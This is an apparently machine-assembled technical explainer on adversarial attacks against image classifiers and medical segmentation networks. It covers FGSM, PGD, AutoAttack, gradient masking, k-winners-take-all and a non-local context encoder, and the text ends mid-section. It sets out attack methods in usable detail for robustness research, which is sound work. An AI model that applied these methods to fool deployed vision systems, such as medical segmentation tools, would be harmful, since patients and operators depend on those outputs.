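# Defending image classifiers and segmentation networks by changing the network: global context, radial basis features and class separation

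## Adversarial images and defences built into the network

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer about it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classifiers. Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some filter the picture before it reaches the network, and some train the network on altered pictures. Others change the network itself by adding layers or rearranging the internal features that separate one class from another, in the hope that a small change to the input will do less damage.

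### One label, or one label per pixel

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A segmentation network does the same for every pixel. For a medical scan of 512 by 512 pixels, it returns 262,144 labels, such as "tumour" or "background", which together outline the tumour.

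An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explains that an attack on a classifier has a single target, the entire image, while in segmentation every pixel is a separate target. The attacker therefore has thousands of labels to flip with one perturbation, and a change that flips one pixel's label may hold its neighbour's label in place. The attacker can still do real harm without flipping every label, since a surgeon can't rely on a tumour outline with half of it missing.

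*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image matter. Such a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so if m is 0.01, moving each value by about 3% of its range shifts the sum by about 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because its expected contribution is zero. The paper argues that modern networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

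### The threat model

A claim that a network is robust means little without a description of the attacks the network should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this description a threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may try to cause any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In a targeted attack on segmentation, the attacker might try to make the network label every pixel of a pedestrian as road.

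A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or perturbations made on another model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box testing as the most common setting in the robustness literature, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues also justify white-box testing by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a designer should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

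The attacker's capabilities usually come down to a norm and a number. The norm is a way of measuring how large a perturbation is:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change all of them, each by up to the limit.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, so many small changes can cost as much as a few large ones.
- L0 is the number of pixels changed, by however much.

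The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Its value is meaningful only if the pixel scale is given. Digital images usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many programs divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. A common L∞ budget is 8 on the first scale, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. With this budget, the attacker can change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108.

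Papers mix the two scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST budget is far larger, since 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 76.5 steps out of 255. Budgets under different norms also cannot be compared directly. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, so an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L∞ budget of 8/255 allow quite different attacks.

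Carlini and colleagues concede that these norms don't represent real attacks well, since an attacker may rotate an image or stick something on a road sign. They argue that a network which fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They also say that an attack must stay within a defence's stated limits to count as breaking it. If researchers claim that a defence is robust up to an L2 length of 1.5, a successful L∞ attack may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence.

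### Following the gradient

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is high when the network's output is far from the correct label. Most attacks leave the parameters alone and adjust the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, gives whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. With x for the original image and y for its correct label:

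x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full budget. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a linear model, this is the best possible L∞ perturbation, but a deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting point may predict the loss poorly at a distance of ε.

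Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Papers call their version iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any value more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on this scale and, as a rule of thumb, set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8.

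Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. It takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed budget after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which means moving to the nearest point within the budget. Under L∞, projection and clipping are the same operation, so the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treats BIM as PGD in its L∞ form. Under L2, the attacker takes a fixed-length step along the gradient itself, then shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than ε. In practice, Mądry and colleagues added a random start, so x₀ is the original image plus random noise within the budget. The attacker can repeat the attack from other starting points and keep the worst result.

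For example, suppose a pixel's original value is 100, the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 107. The second step would raise it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which may happen after the other pixels have changed. To attack a segmentation network, the attacker replaces L with the average loss over all pixels and keeps the rest of the procedure the same.

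Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This depends on the gradients being useful. A network can exhibit gradient masking, where its gradients fail to guide an attack even though adversarial perturbations exist within the budget.

### Four other attacks

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduces the momentum iterative method (MIM), which steps along a running total of gradients instead of the latest one alone. At each step, the attacker multiplies the old total by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, scaled to a standard size. With μ = 0, the method is the same as iterative FGSM. The momentum is meant to carry the search past poor local maxima, so that the perturbations also work on other models.

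Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging one of a given size. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a second term, which measures how far the target class's logit falls short of the highest other logit. A search over c sets the balance between the two terms. The label "CW" in a table of results can be misleading, because some researchers, including Mądry and colleagues, use only the second term and optimise it with PGD under a fixed limit on perturbation size.

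Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) attacks a network without computing its gradients directly. In the version described in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), the attacker slightly changes all the pixels at once in a random pattern of increases and decreases, then in the opposite pattern, and compares the two outputs. Averaging over many patterns gives an estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses to take an ordinary projected step. This is slow because every pattern needs two runs of the network, but it is a useful check on new architectures. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) used it to test whether a network seemed robust only because its architecture obscured its gradients.

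Dense adversary generation, by Xie and colleagues, is an attack designed for segmentation and object detection. The attacker assigns each pixel a wrong label, then repeatedly changes the image to raise the logits of the wrong labels and lower those of the correct ones. Each step uses only the pixels that the network still labels correctly, and changes each value in the image by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack stops when no pixel is labelled correctly or after 200 steps. Because it has no fixed budget ε, its results are hard to compare with those of PGD.

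### Scoring a damaged segmentation

For a classifier, accuracy under attack is a sufficient score. For segmentation, researchers measure how far the predicted region overlaps the true one. With A for the set of pixels in the true region and B for the predicted region, the two usual measures are

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A + pixels in B)

Jaccard = (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A or B or both)

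Both range from 0 to 1. The Jaccard index is also called intersection over union (IoU), and mIoU is its average over the classes, usually including the background.

For example, a lesion could fill a 2 by 2 block in a scan of 4 by 4 pixels, and the network could predict a block of the same size one column too far to the right. The two blocks share 2 pixels and together cover 6, so Dice is 4/8 = 0.5 and Jaccard is 2/6 = 0.33. Of the 14 pixels labelled background in the truth or the prediction, 10 are background in both, so the background IoU is 10/14 = 0.71. The mIoU is the average of 0.33 and 0.71, or 0.52. An attack could also make the lesion vanish from the prediction.

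| Prediction | Dice (lesion) | Jaccard (lesion) | IoU | mIoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shifted by one column | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 75% |
| No lesion at all | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 75% |

The share of correct pixels stays the same, although the second prediction is useless. The mIoU falls but stays well above zero because the IoU for the background is still high. Dice and Jaccard for the lesion fall to zero. The same attack can therefore look mild or severe depending on which measure a paper reports. For a single region, Dice and Jaccard can be converted into each other using Dice = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score, so Dice is never lower than Jaccard.

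### Adversarial training

The best-known defence leaves the network's design alone. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where δ must stay within the budget

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss most for given parameters θ. The outer part is the training, which chooses θ to minimise this worst-case loss, averaged (E) over the data. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the parameters as usual on the perturbed batch. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the inner search finds a true maximum and the network is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds, but Mądry and colleagues showed experimentally that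 the procedure still works.

The computation needed for adversarial training grows with the number of PGD steps. Training on CIFAR-10 used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much work as a normal training update, and the update itself is still needed. Training therefore takes roughly eight times the computation, so a one-day job takes more than a week. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which only about doubles the computation but prepares the network for a much weaker attacker.

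### Changing the network instead

Mądry and colleagues observe that, for a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the lowest worst-case loss that training can reach depends entirely on the architecture. A designer may therefore be able to lower this limit by changing the architecture.

The kinds of defence differ in what it takes to remove them. Removing input preprocessing means deleting the filter in front of the network, which leaves the network itself unchanged. Removing adversarial training means retraining the same layers on clean images. An architectural defence is part of the layers, so removing it leaves a different network. A geometric defence concerns distances in feature space, the space of internal vectors that the network computes from images. It may use a special output layer, or only an extra term in the training loss, in which case the layers can look ordinary. The literature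 does not always separate these kinds of defence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, includes random resizing of the input, PGD adversarial training and a feature denoising block in a single list.

Researchers have studied three families of such defences separately. The first uses global context, which is information from the whole image that influences the prediction at one pixel. These defences typically use a non-local operation, a layer whose output at each position is a weighted average of the features at all positions. Features from the rest of the image are meant to correct those that a perturbation has distorted.

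The second family of defences uses radial basis functions (RBFs). An ordinary unit responds more and more strongly as its input moves along the direction of its weights, and the linear explanation of adversarial perturbations attributes them to this behaviour. The output of an RBF unit depends on the distance between its input and a centre, and usually falls as the distance grows, so an unfamiliar input produces a weak response. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that RBF networks could reduce the vulnerability. They also noted a drawback, since networks are easy to train largely because they are so linear.

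The third defence, class separation, pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart, so that a perturbation must move an image's features further to change its label. How much this helps depends on how much the network amplifies small differences between inputs. If the network doubles every distance in feature space, the gap between classes doubles, but so does the effect of the perturbation.

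Designers can combine any of these defences with adversarial training, and some do. Showing that the architecture contributes to such a network's robustness requires comparing it with a network that had the same adversarial training but lacks the new component.

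## How a robustness test can mislead

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they attack each image and report the share that the network still labels correctly. This share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that works. If the attack is poor, the network looks more robust than it is, and a better attack can lower the reported accuracy.

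Suppose a network labels 100 clean images correctly, but harmful perturbations exist for 60 of them, so its robust accuracy is 40%. If one attack fools it on images 1 to 35, that test gives a robust accuracy of 65%. If another fools it on images 20 to 50, that test gives 69%. Counting an image as robust only when both attacks fail gives 50%, which is closer to the true 40% but still too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count over comparing the averages of separate attacks.

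A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives an example from MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.3. One network's designers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were safe, and their own attacks had left 96.38% correctly classified. The strongest attacks left 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Such proofs are rare because they usually require a network built to make them possible, so most defences have only the upper bound that attacks provide. The proofs also cover only the particular images checked.

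### How an attack loses the gradient

Gradient masking is the most common reason for a bound that is far too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied cases where the masking follows from the design of the defence. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model stated for each defence.

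Some defences contain a step that has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and PGD can't use it to choose its next step. Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a filter whose output looks much like its input, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

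Randomness can also mislead a test. If the network adds fresh noise to every image, a gradient computed with one noise sample may be inaccurate for the next. To correct for this, the attacker averages the gradient over many noise samples at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Very long computations can also ruin a gradient. Backpropagation multiplies together the derivatives of successive steps, and the product of fifty factors of 0.5 is about 10⁻¹⁵. Some defences run an optimisation loop on the image before classifying it, which amounts to a very deep network. Athalye and colleagues attack these defences by rewriting the image in terms of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged and the attacker can skip the loop.

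Even common network components can saturate. A unit saturates when its input reaches a flat part of its response curve, where changing the input hardly changes the output. A bell-shaped RBF unit saturates when its input is far from its centre. The softmax function saturates when one logit is well above the rest, and computer arithmetic can then round the tiny gradient to zero.

### A network that only looks robust

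Take a classifier with two classes. For some image, the correct class has a logit of 11 and the wrong class has a logit of 0. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With p for the wrong class's probability, and z for the logits, its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = p · (∇z_wrong − ∇z_correct)

Here p is 1/(1 + e¹¹), or about 0.000017. The gradient is small, but PGD under L∞ uses only its sign, so the attack still takes full steps in a sensible direction.

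If someone now multiplies both logits by 10, the larger logit stays larger for every image, so the network makes the same decisions and the same perturbations fool it. But the gap is now 110, and p is about e⁻¹¹⁰, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds p to zero, which is called numerical underflow. The gradient and its sign are then also zero, so PGD stays where it started and the attack fails. The attacker can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by 10 or by using the difference between the logits as the loss.

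Croce and Hein observed the same effect in a real CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and a strong version of PGD using this loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%. Attacking with a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, but a less careful evaluator could have claimed almost perfect robustness.

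Ordinary training can produce the same problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines two-class classifiers trained on voting data. Two of the architectures often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and their gradients vanished during attacks. The paper traces this to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in the PyTorch library on NVIDIA chips.

### Warning signs

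Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masked gradients. Each is a result that would be impossible if the attacks were working as well as they could:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should find anything that one large step finds, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more to work with.
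- Accuracy stays above zero however large the budget. With no limit, the attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

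Carlini and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 0.5 as a reference point. On the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with that budget can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. They suggest plotting accuracy against the budget until accuracy reaches zero, and doubling the number of attack steps to see whether accuracy falls further. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, though attacks on one defence took a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

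*Keep It Real* (2025) applies these checks to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. The Hyperprior compression model did well against attacks that used gradients computed through the defence, but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with a substitute network. Against a model that produced more realistic reconstructions, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, which suggests that the model's robustness did not come only from masking. However, the substitute gradients sometimes worked better than the true ones at a budget of 16/255, so a network can pass the check at one budget and fail it at another.

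A network that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues call their longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Even so, other researchers began to accept a defence if it showed none of the five signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that such a defence can appear robust because of masked gradients without showing all the usual signs. The checks also depend on the strength of the attacks used, so comparing a black-box attack with a white-box one means very little if both are weak.

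### AutoAttack

One way to reduce these mistakes is to evaluate every defense with the same reasonably strong test. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and a bad choice can waste most of the run. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, adds some momentum, and checks its progress at set points. With 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The large early steps search the whole range the budget allows,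 and the smaller ones then search around the best point.

One version of Auto-PGD uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to avoid the scaling problem. The basic form, for an image with correct class y, is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the logits are 11, 0 and −5, with the first belonging to the correct class, the loss is −11/16, or about −0.69. Multiplying all three logits by 10 gives −110/160, the same value, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong label.

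The DLR formula needs a third logit, so it does not work for a network with two classes, such as one that separates a lesion from its background. *Busting the Paper Ballot* uses a modified version of DLR for its two-class classifiers. The targeted version of DLR in AutoAttack also uses the fourth-highest logit. The attack targets nine wrong labels in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.

The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help the attack. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses in a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

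Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one network, where the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight, including some that separate classes in feature space. No single attack was reliable. Compared with the best attack on the same network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy in one case left accuracy 89 points higher, Square Attack left it up to 70 points higher, and the DLR version of Auto-PGD never left it more than 12 points higher.

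The drop was modest for ordinary adversarial training, with the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Because the same attacks left this network's robustness mostly intact, a large drop in another network is evidence about its defence as well as the test.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness measurements as particularly sensitive to how researchers configure and implement the attack, and presents AutoAttack as more reliable than PGD with fixed steps.

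### Designing an attack for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence, based on why existing attacks fail against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. The designers of nearly all these defences had already tested them with attacks they considered adaptive. Often, though, they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

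Tramèr and colleagues begin by reading the paper and the code for places where an attack might go wrong. They test these guesses with small experiments, choose a loss and a way to optimise it, and repeat the process when the results give them a better idea. They prefer the simplest attack that might work, usually gradient descent on the whole defence, because a simple attack is easier to repair when it fails. If a defence has many parts, they look for the one or two that matter. One defence ended with log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

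Choosing the loss is often the hardest part. A higher loss should always mean a more successful attack, but many evaluations use a loss for which this isn't true. One of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how much the logits changed. Ordinary PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong label, and the detector flags such confidence, so raising the loss made the attack easier to catch. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until its logits matched those of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and one version of the detector, reported in the original paper to catch 71.4% of attacks, caught only 17%. When they also averaged over the added noise, it caught none.

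An attack with a good loss may still need a different optimiser, and black-box attacks sometimes succeed where gradient-based ones fail. Attack quality also matters during adversarial training, because a network learns little about resisting harmful perturbations if the training attack rarely finds them. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

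No fixed procedure would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated. How much a failed adaptive attack reveals also depends on the effort put into it. It gives a better upper bound on the defence's robustness, but a later attack may still lower that bound.

### k-winners-take-all

One of the thirteen was an architectural defence that deliberately masks gradients. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) changed only the activation function, which a network applies to each layer's output before passing it on. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Their replacement, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets the rest to zero. A constant γ fixes the proportion kept, so a layer with 1,000 values and γ = 0.1 keeps 100.

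The output can jump when the ranking changes. Suppose a layer has the values 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00, and k is 2. The function passes on 3.00, 2.01 and 0. If a perturbation raises the last value to 2.02, the function passes on 3.00, 0 and 2.02. A change of 0.02 in one value switches off one connection to the next layer and switches on another. The ranking in the next layer may then change too, and the effect can grow through the network.

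Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small changes to the input almost always change which values survive, so the gradient describes only a tiny region around the image. They argued that training still works because the output jumps much less often when the weights change than when the image changes. They also doubted that BPDA would help an attacker, who would have to approximate every layer, causing errors to build up.

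k-WTA looked encouraging in tests on CIFAR-10. Under the strongest attack tried, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, kept 13.1% accuracy with k-WTA at γ = 0.1 and fell to zero with ReLU. With adversarial training, accuracy was 50.7% with k-WTA and 43.6% with ReLU. k-WTA lowered accuracy on clean images by three to five percentage points.

The defence also appeared to pass a standard check. Xiao and colleagues reported that black-box attacks worked less well than white-box ones, even when they made the perturbations on an independently trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues objected that such transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can learn quite different internal features. The original tests did not include black-box attacks that query the defended network directly, and they used only 20 to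 40 gradient steps, with no repeated runs.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find harmful perturbations by luck. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit as they moved a short distance from a clean image. Even when the input changed by no more than 0.1%, the gap formed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient measures only the slope within a plateau, so it doesn't reveal the jump at its edge.

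The final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Each pixel value in these points typically differed from the original by 8/255, the largest change the attack was allowed to make. Averaging removes much of what is specific to a single plateau and leaves the broader trend. The attack took 100 such steps, or about two million gradient computations per image. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network to 0% and that of the adversarially trained one to 0.16%.

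Croce and Hein tested a different k-WTA network, a DenseNet-121 for which the original paper had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy. The gradient-based attacks did worse than Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and this was a clear warning sign. FAB never succeeded and the two versions of Auto-PGD left 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy, while Square Attack left only 20.44%. Together, these four attacks make up AutoAttack, and they left 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so even the AutoAttack figure was at least somewhat too high. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) criticises the original black-box test because its attacker neither adapted to the defence nor queried it.

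| k-WTA network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Claimed accuracy under attack | After re-evaluation | Attack used in re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% | Averaged gradients |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% | Averaged gradients |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.3% | 52.4% | 18.5% | AutoAttack |

The second row is the strongest evidence against the idea that k-WTA adds robustness to adversarial training. The ReLU network in the original comparison kept 43.6% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack that network again, but the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues still kept 44.04% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network with k-WTA kept almost no accuracy. The jumps that defeated PGD during testing were also present during adversarial training.

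## The non-local context encoder for medical segmentation

He, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Local Context Encoder*, describe a module for medical segmentation networks that mixes information from the whole image into the features at every position. Its layers are smooth, without the jumps of k-winners-take-all, a defence from the same year, and its reported results are far better. They trained a segmentation network with these modules on ordinary chest X-rays, without adversarial training. In their test, an attacker who could change every pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255 barely altered the network's lung outlines.

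He and colleagues consider medical segmentation especially vulnerable to attack because good training images are scarce, and a network that overfits a small training set tends to be sensitive to noise. They also see adversarial training as limited, because the perturbed training images come from particular models and attacks. They wanted a component that a designer could add to any segmentation network.

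The non-local context encoder (NLCE) addresses a limitation of convolution, the basic operation in image networks. A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, often 3 by 3 positions. Stacking convolutions widens the neighbourhood, but a deep stack is harder to train. The NLCE covers the entire image in one layer. It first replaces local features with a mixture of features from across the image, then computes a summary of the image and uses it to strengthen or weaken whole feature channels.

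### A weighted average over every position

The module's input is a feature map, a grid of H by W positions with a vector of C numbers at each. Each of the C numbers belongs to one channel, which might respond to edges or to dark regions. With N = H × W, the vectors are x₁ to x_N. For any two positions i and j, the module computes a weight:

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ))

Here θ and φ each multiply a vector by a learned matrix, and the dot is the ordinary dot product. The weight is large when the two transformed vectors are long and point in similar directions. The output at position i is then a weighted average over all positions:

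yᵢ = (1/S) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) g(xⱼ), with S = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The function g is another learned matrix, and dividing by S makes the weights add up to one. (He and colleagues print S as a sum over i, which is presumably a typo.) They take this design, called the non-local operation, from Wang and colleagues' work on non-local neural networks.

For example, suppose the map has three positions, and the dot products of position 1 with positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If g gives 10, 4 and 1 at these positions, the output at position 1 is about 7.7. The formula does not include the distance between positions, so a matching feature in the opposite corner of the map gets as much weight as an equally good match in an adjacent position.

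The module then adds the original feature back, after multiplying the average by one more learned matrix W:

zᵢ = W yᵢ + xᵢ

Designers call this a residual connection. It lets the network keep its local detail, which a segmentation network needs to draw a sharp boundary.

### A summary that rescales the channels

The rest of the module computes a single description of the whole image. It uses a codebook, a set of K learned vectors called codewords, which serve as typical features. He and colleagues credit this idea to Zhang and colleagues' context encoding network. A small convolution first changes each zᵢ to the length of the codewords, giving z′ᵢ. The module then compares z′ᵢ with each codeword dₖ and records the difference, rᵢₖ = z′ᵢ − dₖ, multiplied by a weight that falls with distance:

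aᵢₖ = exp(−sₖ‖rᵢₖ‖²) / Σₗ exp(−sₗ‖rᵢₗ‖²)

In this soft assignment, each feature belongs partly to every codeword and mostly to the nearest ones. The learned factor sₖ controls how sharply the weight for codeword k falls off with distance. For example, if a one-dimensional feature is 1, the codewords are at 0 and 4, and s = 0.1 for both, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The differences are 1 and −3, so the feature contributes 0.69 to the record for the codeword at 0 and −0.93 to the record for the codeword at 4.

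For each codeword, the module adds up these contributions over all N positions. It normalises each total, sets negative values to zero, and adds the K results together. This gives one context vector e for the image. A last learned matrix and a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turn e into one scaling factor per channel:

γ = sigmoid(W_γ e)

The module multiplies every channel by its factor. A sigmoid input of 2 gives a factor of 0.88, which leaves the channel nearly intact, while an input of −2 gives 0.12, which almost removes it. The same factor applies at every position, so a change in e affects the channel across the whole image.

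### Where the modules sit

He and colleagues built the module into a complete network, the non-local context encoding network (NLCEN). It starts with a ResNet, a standard image classifier whose successive stages produce smaller feature maps. For an input of 256 by 256 pixels, stages conv2 to conv5 of a standard ResNet produce maps of 64 by 64, 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions. One NLCE module follows each of these stages. The module computes about 16.8 million pairwise weights on the largest map, where N is 4,096, and 4,096 weights on the smallest, where N is 64.

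The four outputs, E₂ to E₅, enter a feature pyramid, which passes information from the coarse maps back to the fine ones. The network converts E₅ into the top level, P₅, then enlarges P₅ and adds it to E₄ to get P₄, and repeats this step down to P₂. Each of the four levels produces a coarse segmentation. A refinement stage then processes the levels, enlarges them to a common size, joins them and produces the final segmentation.

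The training loss is the mean of the four coarse segmentation losses plus 0.25 times the refined segmentation loss, so all five segmentations have the same weight. At test time, the network uses only the refined segmentation.

### Averaging and noise

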